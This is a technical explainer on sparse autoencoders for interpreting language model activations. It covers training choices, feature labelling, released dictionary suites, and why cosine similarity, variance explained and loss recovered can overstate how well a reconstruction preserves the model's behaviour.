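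Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma, though, it disturbed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting they tried, 16 features per token. All the standard rules also seem to leave room for improvement. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, replace σ with a learned curve, a ratio of two polynomials that all features share. Existing ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs given this curve reconstructed activations better at the same L0 after brief retraining, in three language models.

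The SAE with the lowest error at a given L0 can still learn the wrong features, although most of these papers compare designs by that error. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated artificial activations from 50 known features, with 11 active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only 5 at a time. Its squared error was 2.73, while an SAE that they built from the true directions had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. The trained SAE reduced its error by blending features that tend to occur together into each direction. When they set L0 to 11, training recovered the true directions.

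### Dead features and the scale of the input

Some features stop firing during training and never recover. A feature with a coefficient of zero contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error produces no gradient to adjust it. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their features died.

Two changes reduced the share of dead features to 7% in the largest dictionary, which had 16 million directions. The first was to initialize the encoder's rows as copies of the feature directions. The second was to add an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to capture what the live ones miss. This loss uses the dead features with the highest scores to reconstruct the current reconstruction error, and adds their squared error to the main loss with a small weight.

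Training also depends on the scale of the activations, which can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers, so the same λ would have very different effects at different layers. McDougall and colleagues divide all the activations at a site by one fixed number, chosen so that their average squared length is 1. After training, they fold that number into the SAE's weights, so it doesn't affect what the finished SAE can reconstruct. Gao and colleagues instead subtract the mean of each activation's coordinates and then scale every activation to length 1. This discards the original mean and length, so anyone who wants to put the reconstruction back into the model has to store both separately.

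Some developers also leave out problematic activations. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which describes SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, reports filtering out activations of extreme length during training. In two of the models, these occur especially at the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the Qwen developers do not specify the cut-off, and that several other suites exclude the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Reconstruction figures from such a suite may therefore be a poor guide to how well its SAEs reconstruct the excluded tokens.

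### Scoring features by cosine

Dividing every activation by the same number preserves the differences in length between tokens. Ignoring offsets and biases, doubling an activation's length doubles all its scores. But RMSNorm removes the overall length before a transformer's blocks read the residual stream. Naihin and Stambler (2026) therefore argue in *Size Doesn't Matter* that the encoder is measuring length, which has little effect on the model's output. They found that swapping the directions of random pairs of activations changed the model's predictions 219 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as swapping their lengths.

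They replace the score for feature i with

sᵢ = C · ‖x_c‖ᵃ · cos(x_c, wᵢ) + bᵢ

Here x_c is the activation minus the decoder's offset, wᵢ is the encoder row for the feature, bᵢ is its bias, and C and a are learned numbers. If a is 1, this is the ordinary dot product up to a constant factor. If a is 0, only direction matters. Training started at 0 and settled at about 0.26, at which doubling an activation's length raises the first term by only about 20%. In a second version, every feature learned its own exponent. The average was about 0.08, and no feature went above 0.5. (This cosine compares an activation with an encoder row, not with its reconstruction.)

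The main experiment used layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with dictionaries of 65,536 directions, BatchTopK selection and 500 million tokens of training text. The dictionaries reconstructed the activations almost equally well. Naihin and Stambler then measured how accurately the single best feature could predict the labels in eight datasets of labelled texts, a test called top-1 probing.

| Encoder score | Variance explained | Top-1 probing accuracy |
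|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.770 | 0.667 |
| Cosine, one shared exponent | 0.769 | 0.808 |
| Cosine, one exponent per feature | 0.771 | 0.813 |

They think the ordinary SAE uses most of its dictionary to detect the length of activations. It had 55,789 features with no counterpart in the cosine dictionary, and 86% of these features' activity fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations. They attribute about 87% of the improvement to features that only the cosine dictionary contains. However, when they froze all the weights and swapped the two dictionaries' scoring rules as a control, probing accuracy depended on the rule rather than the dictionary. This complicates their explanation, because it suggests that the ordinary dictionary already held many of the useful directions and that the dot product made them hard to read.

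The improvement also varies between models and tasks. It was only 3.4 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B, and disappeared at deep layers in three models that use LayerNorm. The ordinary SAE was 3.5 points better at classifying sentiment. Still, two dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well and differ considerably in how useful their individual features are.

### How a direction gets a meaning

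Training produces directions without labels, and people or other language models work out afterwards what each one represents. They usually start by collecting the texts on which a feature has its largest coefficients and looking for what those texts share. Researchers can also start from a concept, such as a language or a writing style, and compare each feature's average coefficient on texts with and without it. They then pick the features with the largest difference.

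People can't practically read examples for millions of features, so language models now write most of the descriptions. McDougall and colleagues show a model some texts that make a feature fire and some that don't, and ask it to explain the difference. They then give a model the explanation and a shuffled list of texts, and ask it to pick out the ones that make the feature fire. The explanation scores higher when the model's answers are more accurate.

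An explanation of a feature can score highly and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop". That explanation has high recall, since it predicts nearly all the cases in which the feature fires, but low precision, since it also predicts firing in many cases where the feature doesn't fire. The texts with the largest coefficients can also be misleading, because a feature may have a clear meaning there and a much less clear one elsewhere. When Gao and colleagues looked at randomly chosen activations, many of them, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear meaning.

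The share of features that count as interpretable depends heavily on the test. Naihin and Stambler had one language model describe 1,000 features from each of their dictionaries and another predict from the descriptions where the features would fire. Only 19% to 21% counted as interpretable, whether the encoder used cosine or the dot product. This is low for a method used mainly because people can understand its features, though a meaningful feature can fail the test if its description is poor.

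Researchers test how a feature affects the model by changing its coefficient, since the texts it fires on show only when it is active. This technique, called steering, adds α times the feature's direction to the activation and runs the rest of the model on the result. The addition is equivalent to raising the feature's coefficient by α while leaving the other coefficients and the reconstruction error unchanged.

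*Qwen-Scope* gives two examples. In one, a Qwen3 model answering an English prompt drifted into Chinese partway through, and a Chinese-language feature was highly active. Suppressing that feature kept the answer in English. In the other, strengthening a feature for classical Chinese gave a modern story a classical style. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used features that fire during refusals to push Qwen3 models towards refusing requests, including harmless ones. Their measure was rather crude because it counted any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal.

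Gao and colleagues removed features from GPT-2 small one at a time and measured how widely each removal's effect spread across the scores for possible tokens, over up to 16 positions in the text. On average, removing a feature changed the equivalent of 10–14% of the scores, compared with 60% for removing one ordinary coordinate of the residual stream. The features therefore had much narrower effects than the model's own coordinates, which is some evidence that they are better units of description.

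### Which dictionaries are available

Training a dictionary for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so several groups have released suites of trained dictionaries. In 2024, Gemma Scope covered Gemma 2 models and Llama Scope covered Llama 3.1 8B. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the larger Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. Two suites for Qwen models followed in 2026: Qwen-Scope and the Qwen3-Instruct SAE of He and colleagues, who promised to publish its weights.

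| Suite | Models | Where it reads | Directions | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B parameters, base and instruction-tuned | Residual stream, attention and MLP at every layer | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream at every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Instruction-tuned Qwen3, 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Residual stream, attention and MLP at every layer; for 8B, only the residual stream at layers 0 to 8 | 16,000 or 65,000 (for 1.7B) | 80 or 160 (for 1.7B) |

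An SAE trained on the residual stream reconstructs the layer's output, while one trained on the MLP's output reconstructs an update to the stream. The attention SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 take the outputs of the attention heads before the block's final matrix is applied, so they describe an earlier stage of the update. The suite has million-direction dictionaries only for the residual stream, at four layers of each model. It also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input.

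*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of about 262,000 directions with an L0 of 30 to 60 for finding features connected with a particular behaviour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would consider that L0 low, because in their experiments on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, small groups of features predicted labels best at an L0 of around 200, which is higher than any value in the table. Their dictionaries had 32,768 directions, though, and the best L0 may differ for other models and dictionary sizes.

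## What does cosine similarity show about a reconstruction, and what does it hide?

Whichever dictionary we use, we need a measure of how closely its reconstruction x̂ matches the activation x. Two measures are common besides cosine similarity. The relative error is the length of the reconstruction error divided by the length of the activation, ‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x‖. Like the cosine, it has a value for each token, which researchers usually average. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) instead adds up the squared errors of all tokens before dividing:

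FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. People often quote the variance explained, which is 1 − FVU, so they describe an FVU of 0.01 as "99% of variance explained".

### How cosine relates to error

Let c be the cosine between x and x̂, and let r = ‖x̂‖ / ‖x‖ be the ratio of their lengths. Expanding ‖x − x̂‖² and dividing by ‖x‖² gives

(relative error)² = 1 − 2rc + r² = (r − c)² + 1 − c²

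For a positive cosine, the right-hand side is smallest when r = c, so the best scaling makes the reconstruction slightly shorter than the activation. The relative error is then √(1 − c²).

| Cosine | Smallest possible relative error | Share of squared length missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 44% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 31% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 14% | 2% |
| 0.999 | 4.5% | 0.2% |

A reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original activation still has an error of at least 31% of the activation's length. Cosines close to 1 are also hard to compare by eye, because halving this minimum error requires cutting the gap between the cosine and 1 to about a quarter, for example by going from 0.96 to 0.99.

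If all activations have the same length and average to zero, FVU is the average squared relative error. Real activations meet neither condition, so FVU can be much better or much worse than the cosine similarity suggests. Suppose half the activations are (100, 10) and half are (100, −10), and the reconstruction is always their average, (100, 0). The cosine similarity is 0.995 for every token, but FVU is 1 because the reconstruction captures none of the variation between tokens.

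Suppose that 99 tokens have activations of length 10 and errors of length 5, while one has an activation of length 1,000 and an error of length 10. FVU is about 0.003, which looks excellent, but 99 of the 100 tokens have a relative error of 50%. If each reconstruction is scaled to minimize its error, the average cosine is about 0.87, so cosine is the better indicator of poor reconstruction here.

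### Errors in length

The table gives only the smallest error possible at each cosine. If a reconstruction has a cosine of 0.99 but half the activation's length, its relative error is 51%, not 14%. Shrinkage produces errors of this kind. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports, separately from cosine, the average lengths of the activations and reconstructions and a measure of systematic bias.

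An error in length may do less harm than the relative error implies, judging by Naihin and Stambler's experiment with swapped lengths and directions. But length still affects the direction of the stream after the block adds its update. Adding (0, 10) to a stream of (50, 0) gives (50, 10), while adding it to a stream half as long, (25, 0), gives (25, 10), which points in a noticeably different direction.

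### A few directions can determine the score

Suppose an activation has length 100 along one direction and length 10 across all the others combined. A reconstruction that keeps only the first direction has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original, but it loses everything specific to the token if that information lies entirely in the other directions.

Some language models come close to this. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) splits the cosine between two activations into the contributions of their coordinates. In one layer of XLNet, an older language model, two randomly chosen tokens had an average cosine of 0.98, and a single coordinate contributed over 99% of it. A reconstruction that returned the activation of a random other token would therefore average 0.98 in that layer. In one layer of BERT, cosines computed without one coordinate accounted for less than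 5% of the variation in the original cosines.

Timkey and van Schijndel then set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosine did not have a dominant effect on the predictions. To correct for this, they subtracted each coordinate's mean and divided by its standard deviation, which made cosines agree better with people's judgements of word similarity. This changes the inner product, so the resulting cosines aren't comparable with ordinary ones.

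*Cannot Wait to Verify* (2026) describes a method that speeds up text generation by using approximate hidden states. The method uses cosine similarity to signal when to refresh them, because it takes little compute. The paper states that a high cosine does not certify an approximate state as correct, since two states can still differ in small components that later layers depend on.

### Massive activations

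Massive activations are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. Early MLP blocks produce them, and they help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention largely regardless of their meaning. The first token of a text is often an attention sink. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan, November 2026) examines how these values affect the evaluation of SAEs.

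They studied ten models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, Qwen-2.5-7B, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2. In the middle layers, about 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). For each model they trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features and four times as many feature directions as dimensions.

The error along PC1 is perpendicular to the rest of the error, so FVU splits exactly into two parts. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

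FVU = w · FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) · FVU(rest)

The SAEs reproduced PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is negligible and FVU(rest) is approximately FVU / (1 − w). In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.89%, so FVU(rest) is about 890 times the reported FVU. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside PC1.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total variance missed | Missed outside PC1 | Missed outside PC1 after the repair below |
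|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

The total score can rank models in the wrong order. On total variance missed, the Qwen SAEs look about 180 times better than those for Gemma 2 9B, but they are clearly worse outside PC1. They still learn something useful there: the Qwen SAE missed 32% of the variance outside PC1, while choosing the 64 largest principal components for each token missed 47% on the same data with the same number of coefficients.

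PC1 also matters for next-token prediction. Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's coefficient on PC1 with the average coefficient, which raised Qwen's cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from 2.58 to 8.44. Doing the same to a random direction barely changed the loss. In Llama 3.1 8B, the loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 with the overall average, but stayed at 2.60 with the average for the token's position in the text. PC1 therefore seems to be essential in Llama but to hold very little information about the particular token.

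Delisle and Tan measured FVU, but the same arithmetic applies to the cosine between activations and reconstructions. If 99.89% of an activation's squared length lies along one direction, a reconstruction that gets this direction right but misses a third of the remaining squared length has a cosine of about 0.9998.

A token with a massive activation can dominate FVU, but an average cosine counts every token equally. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, so these first tokens should affect an average cosine much less than they affect FVU. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7% because large activations also occur at later positions. Cosine is most misleading when ordinary tokens also share a large component, as in XLNet.

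### Important features that depend on the random seed

Massive activations also distort the ranking of features by importance. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the loss rose when each was removed from the reconstruction. They then trained more SAEs on the same data from different random starting points, and counted a feature as recurring if another SAE had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. In five of the models, the top 50 features recurred less often than 50 chosen at random, although one would expect the most important features to recur most reliably. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of the random ones.

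A dictionary can build one large direction in many ways. Let PC1 be (1, 0), and suppose a dictionary contains (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). Using 10 of each gives (10, 0), because their second components cancel. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the pair could lean away from PC1 in many other directions and reconstruct it equally well. TopK limits only how many features are active, so it doesn't favor any one solution, and each training run finds a different one.

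Removing one feature from this pair leaves (5, −8.7) or (5, 8.7), which has a large error in a direction where the activation had no component. This can make a feature look very important when it was only cancelling another. To test this, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature's contribution that was perpendicular to PC1, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four models, this did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole contribution.

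An L1 penalty should help, since the pair needs coefficients totalling 20, while a single feature pointing along PC1 needs only 10. Although L1 penalties cause shrinkage, adding one to the TopK SAE for GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features that recurred across runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, with less than a 1% change in sparsity or reconstruction error. Most of the top 50 still leaned away from PC1, so the penalty didn't work quite as the example suggests, but different runs now mostly found the same features.

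Delisle and Tan recommend a repair they call bypass, which needs no penalty. They subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The variance missed outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen and by 1–5% in the others. Substituting the reconstruction into Qwen raised the loss by 0.065 instead of 0.115.

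Much of the benefit probably comes from freeing up features. On tokens with massive activations in three of the models, the standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features on directions that overlapped with PC1. Bypass uses one extra number per token, the PC1 coefficient. But when Delisle and Tan cut the SAE to 63 active features to compensate, bypass kept over 99% of the improvement in Qwen and 68–80% in the three other models they tested.

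For an SAE that is already trained, one can leave features that overlap with PC1 out of the ranking. This made the top 50 features about as reproducible as bypass did, though it can't improve the reconstruction. Neither method makes the whole dictionary stable, and with bypass only 44–68% of all features recurred. Bypass also changed the average accuracy of classifying texts with small groups of features by less than one percentage point in every model.

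### The same check on released dictionaries

Delisle and Tan also divided the FVU outside PC1 by the total FVU for several public suites. A ratio of 1 means that the two are equal, so the total FVU does not understate the error outside PC1. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and 98.8 for Qwen-Scope.

Excluding PC1 can remove one dictionary's apparent advantage over another. One Gemma Scope 2 dictionary for the middle of Gemma 3 1B missed 17% of the total variance but 36% of the variance outside PC1, about twice the share. A Llama Scope dictionary for the middle of Llama 3.1 8B missed 32% of both. The comparison is rough because the models and the numbers of active features differ.

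The Qwen-Scope figure reflects the fact that extreme activations were filtered out during training. When Delisle and Tan removed the longest 0.8% of activations from the test data, the ratio fell to about 1.03 at the early and middle layers they checked. With every token included, the dictionaries at the early layer did slightly worse than always returning the average activation. Qwen-Scope's dictionaries are usable on ordinary tokens but can fail badly on the small group that their training left out.

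OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries avoid the problem by scaling every activation to length 1, so that a massive activation counts no more than any other. For one of these dictionaries, the ratio was 1.03 in the normalised coordinates and 10.9 in the original ones. Normalisation fixes the score but doesn't necessarily improve the dictionary. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B on activations normalised this way, the variance missed outside PC1 rose from 32% to 47% in the original coordinates.

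The problem also varies by layer. In Pythia 1.4B, PC1 accounted for over 90% of the variance at an early and a middle layer, but only 11% at the last layer, where 96% of the top 50 features recurred without any repair.

### When variance explained and cosine disagree

A small research log from February 2026, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, compares the measures side by side in three Pythia models. It uses TopK SAEs at a middle layer, each trained on 10 million tokens. The last column below gives the rise in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaced the activation. With 8 active features per token, the results were:

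| Model | Variance explained | Cosine | Relative error | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 81% | 0.856 | 51% | 63% |
| Pythia 160M | 91% | 0.869 | 49% | 67% |
| Pythia 410M | 96% | 0.809 | 57% | 73% |

The dictionary for the largest model explains almost all of the variance, but it has the worst cosine similarity and relative error of the three dictionaries and damages its model's predictions the most. The relative errors are close to √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine similarity. This suggests that most of the error is in direction, not length.

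Variance explained rose because the total variance grew faster than the error. In a companion run, the squared error per token was almost four times as large in the 410M model as in the 70M model (161 versus 44), while the total variance per token was about 18 times as large (4,131 versus 227). This looks like the effect Delisle and Tan describe, because the variance at that layer of the 410M model was spread over the equivalent of only 1.2 dimensions out of 1,024.

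The evidence about model size is weak because the log has only one training run per setting and the 95% confidence intervals for the rise in loss overlap between models. With 32 or more active features, the rise in loss no longer grew steadily with model size. With 64, the 410M model had a lower cosine than the 160M model (0.901 against 0.934) but a very slightly smaller rise in loss, so a lower cosine didn't reliably mean a larger rise in loss.

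Longer training also removed part of the effect. With 32 active features and 100 million training tokens, the rise in loss fell to 10% for the 70M model and 8% for the 410M model, which reversed their order. With 8 features, where the original gap was widest, the log includes a longer run only for the 70M model. Training on five times as many tokens cut its rise in loss from 66% to 33%. Without the same run for the larger models, we can't tell how much of the gap came from undertrained dictionaries. The arithmetic behind the high variance explained holds either way.

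### Skipping a layer can score 0.98

A layer's output is its input plus an update, so skipping the layer can still give a high cosine similarity with the true output. If the input has length 50 and the layer adds a perpendicular update of length 10, the output has length about 51 and its cosine similarity with the input is 0.981.

A reconstruction with the same cosine to the output has an error of at least 10 (19.6% of the output's length of 51), which is as long as the whole update. Keeping the error down to a tenth of the update would require a cosine of over 0.9998. The comparison is much clearer after subtracting the true input from both the output and its reconstruction. Skipping the layer then leaves a vector of zeros, which has a relative error of 100%.

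The skipping score can be higher still if the update is not perpendicular to the stream. An update that points along the stream only lengthens it, so skipping the layer gives a cosine of 1. Csordás and colleagues found that updates in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B tend to have a positive cosine with the stream, whereas many earlier ones have a negative cosine, so they partly erase what is there. The score also depends on the token. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that in Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, the attention sink's normalised state barely changes from layer to layer once the sink has formed, while other tokens' normalised states gradually drift.

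Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem when studying whole layers in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They tested how well a single matrix could turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. The score was around 0.99 out of 1, which suggested that the layers were almost linear, but it dropped considerably when they subtracted each layer's input and predicted only the update. They attribute the high score partly to the small size of the updates.

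Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, separate the old content of the stream from the new more directly. They found that adjacent layers of Gemma 3 1B had very similar activations. When they fed the layer 11 activation back into the stream at layer 4 and reran the model, perplexity fell from 30.8 to 29.7. Feeding back only the difference between the two layers' activations lowered it to 29.2, while feeding back the layer 4 activation itself raised it to 31.1. The benefit evidently came from what the layers in between had added.

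Comparing whole outputs is reasonable for some purposes, such as deciding which layers one could remove. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) distinguishes the output from the update and uses the output for this question. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) likewise looks for groups of layers whose input and output are very similar. Even then, a small update can matter. Csordás and colleagues report that removing half of a model's layers in earlier work had little effect on a broad knowledge test but a larger effect on maths. In their own experiments, skipping a late layer hardly changed what later layers computed, yet late layers were about as important to the final prediction as early ones.

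Comparing the updates themselves removes the input's contribution, but a few directions can also dominate an update. The outputs of the simple fitted maps that Yoo tested had a cosine close to 1 with the full update. The part they missed pointed in a different direction, often more than 60 degrees away, and was spread over many more directions than the full update.

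## Does the model still predict the same text when a reconstruction replaces the activation?

Cosine similarity and variance explained compare vectors, but they say little about what the model does with those vectors. Splicing tests this directly. At a single layer it works as follows:

1. Run the original model on a text and record its next-token probabilities at every position.
2. Run it again as far as the chosen layer and take the activation x for each token.
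3. Encode and decode each activation with the SAE to get the reconstruction x̂.
4. Put x̂ in place of x, usually for every token, and run the remaining layers with their original weights.
5. Compare the new probabilities with the recorded ones.

If the SAE reconstructs the residual stream, x̂ is all that the later layers receive from the earlier ones, so they lose whatever was in the reconstruction error. An SAE for an attention or MLP update replaces only one term of the running sum, which usually does less damage. Errors also spread from token to token, because later attention blocks read the spliced activations of earlier tokens. (Splicing at several layers at once compounds the errors further.)

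### Rise in loss and "loss recovered"

The most common score is the rise in cross-entropy loss. At each position, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The overall loss is the average over positions, measured in nats. If splicing raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.3, the typical probability of the correct token falls by 26%, and perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) rises from 20 to 27.

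Many papers convert the rise into a percentage:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

Here L is the original loss, L_SAE is the loss after splicing, and L_zero is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, uses an equivalent formula.

This score makes the dictionary look better than it is, because the comparison is with zeroing the whole residual stream partway through the model, which destroys the model's predictions. Suppose L is 3.0 and L_zero is 12.0. (Giving 50,000 tokens equal probability would produce a loss of only 10.8, so the zeroed model is worse than a uniform guess.) An SAE that raises the loss to 3.3 recovers 96.7%, and one that doubles the loss to 6.0 still recovers 67%. But even an increase of 0.3 nats is large, roughly the gap between Pythia 410M and Pythia 2.8B, a model almost seven times as large, on the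 text collection that both were trained on.

A more telling measure is the amount of compute needed to train a model with the same loss. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) cites Gao and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 with a TopK SAE spliced in predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Converting loss to compute requires a curve of loss against compute for similar models, which outsiders often don't have.

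A high percentage of loss recovered can still mean noticeably worse predictions. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B recover 98.3% of the loss and explain 77.6% of the variance, averaged over layers, and concludes that the reconstructions preserve the model's predictive behaviour. If L and L_zero were 9 nats apart, as in the example, the missing 1.7% would raise the loss by 0.15 nats and lower the typical probability of the correct token by 14%.

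Some researchers use the average activation as the baseline instead of zeros, as in *SharedSAE* (2026). *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that zeros push the model into states it never normally reaches. The average contains whatever most tokens have in common, so the score depends more on what the SAE recovers about each token. If the average gave a loss of 7.0 in the example, the SAE that scored 96.7% would score 92.5%.

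Even this baseline may be easy to beat in models with massive activations. In Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing just the coefficient on PC1 with its mean more than tripled the loss, so replacing the whole activation with its mean would probably be about as destructive. Reporting L and L_SAE themselves avoids the problem.

### Equal loss, different predictions

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose the original model gives that token a probability of 0.5 and two other tokens 0.4 and 0.1. If splicing in the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of the other two, the loss stays at 0.69, even though a different token is now second most likely. Averaging the loss over tokens can also hide changes, because better predictions on some tokens can cancel worse ones on others.

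KL divergence takes every token in the vocabulary into account. If p is the original distribution and q is the distribution after splicing, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

with the sum running over all tokens v. In the example, this is 0.4 × log 4 − 0.1 × log 4, or 0.42. KL divergence is never negative, so changes at different positions can't cancel. It is also the rise in loss we would expect if the next token were drawn from the original model's own distribution. The two measures therefore differ only because real text doesn't follow that distribution exactly.

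Loss and KL divergence can move in opposite directions. The SAE design in *ScopeSAE* (2026) lowers the model's loss when spliced in, but its KL divergence from the original model is about 4.5 times that of a TopK SAE with the same number of active features. According to the paper, the reconstruction discards parts of the activation that don't help to predict the next token, which shifts probability towards the right answer. That may be useful, but the spliced model no longer makes the same predictions as the original.

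KL divergence is the better measure of whether the model's predictions stay the same, even though it also counts small shifts among unlikely tokens that one could reasonably dismiss as noise. A model's confident mistakes are part of its behaviour, and a dictionary that corrects them gives a misleading picture of the model.

Like a score based on loss, a score based on KL divergence can make a reconstruction look better than it is. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) divides the KL divergence after splicing in the reconstruction by the KL divergence after zeroing the activation, and this divisor is again very large.

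A good splicing score also doesn't guarantee good features. *SAEBench* treats the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as a necessary but not sufficient test. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with an encoder or decoder frozen at random values did only modestly worse on loss and KL divergence than fully trained SAEs.

### Why equally large errors do unequal harm

Two reconstructions can have the same length and the same cosine with the activation, and still affect the predictions very differently. For a small error, the loss on one token changes by approximately

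ΔL ≈ g · (x̂ − x)

where g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes along each coordinate. Let x be (10, 0, 0) and g be (0, 0.5, 0.01). The reconstructions (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) both have a cosine of 0.995 with x, but (10, 1, 0) raises the loss by about 0.5 and (10, 0, 1) by about 0.01.

The change can also be negative, so if errors point in random directions, the changes mostly cancel over many tokens. A rise in the average loss therefore comes from the curvature of the loss, which the formula leaves out, or from errors that consistently increase the loss. KL divergence has no first-order term because it is at its minimum when the error is zero. Its leading term is ½ eᵀHe, which Thrash and colleagues used to choose which directions to delete. This term also depends on the error's direction.

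In *Features that Make a Difference* (2024), Olmo, Wilson and colleagues tested the first-order formula by adding random vectors to activations in GPT-2. The length of the added vector correlated only weakly with the change in loss. The formula generally predicted the change better, especially for small vectors and in later layers. A vector's effect could vary by up to a factor of 1,000 depending on its direction. They then built an SAE that takes the gradient into account when it selects features. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary TopK SAE at the same sparsity and raised the loss slightly less.

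Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, went further and dropped the reconstruction error from training altogether. Their end-to-end SAEs minimise the KL divergence after splicing, plus a sparsity penalty. In GPT-2 small, whose loss was 3.14, they compared three SAEs at the same layer:

| What the SAE learned to match | L0 | Rise in loss |
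|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| The model's predictions | 27.5 | 0.144 |
| The predictions and the activations at later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 |

The SAE trained only on predictions harmed the model's predictions as little as the ordinary SAE did, while using fewer than half as many active features, but activations in the layers after the splice were much further from the originals. The spliced model may therefore have reached similar predictions by a different computation, such as one using directions that the original model uses for something else. Braun and colleagues added the penalty on later activations to prevent this, and it brought the errors in later layers close to those of the ordinary SAE. Training either end-to-end version took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training the ordinary SAE.

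### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

If direction matters this much, an SAE's errors might point in harmful directions. Wes Gurnee tested this in 2024 on GPT-2 small, using 2 million tokens of text. For each activation x, Gurnee compared the effect of splicing in the reconstruction x̂ with that of splicing in a random point at the same distance from x. In the residual stream, the reconstructions gave a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random points did, depending on the layer, and a rise in loss about 2 to 4 times as high. Training had made the errors small, but they seemed to point in more harmful directions than random errors of the same size.

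For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap there because an SAE for the residual stream replaces the sum of the earlier layers' outputs, while an attention SAE replaces the output of a single block.

Correcting the lengths of the reconstructions for shrinkage did not remove the gap. The gap could also have arisen because SAE errors on neighbouring tokens resemble one another and add up, whereas the random errors are independent. To check this, Gurnee replaced only the activation at position 32 in each of 16,000 texts. All the KL divergences fell, but the divergence for the reconstruction was still more than twice that for the random point. The same was true at the next position in every layer except the last.

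The gap varied widely between tokens. For some individual tokens, Gurnee compared the reconstruction's effect with the effects of 500 random points. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as a typical random point, but many others did far more. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers, but rare tokens were no more affected than common ones.

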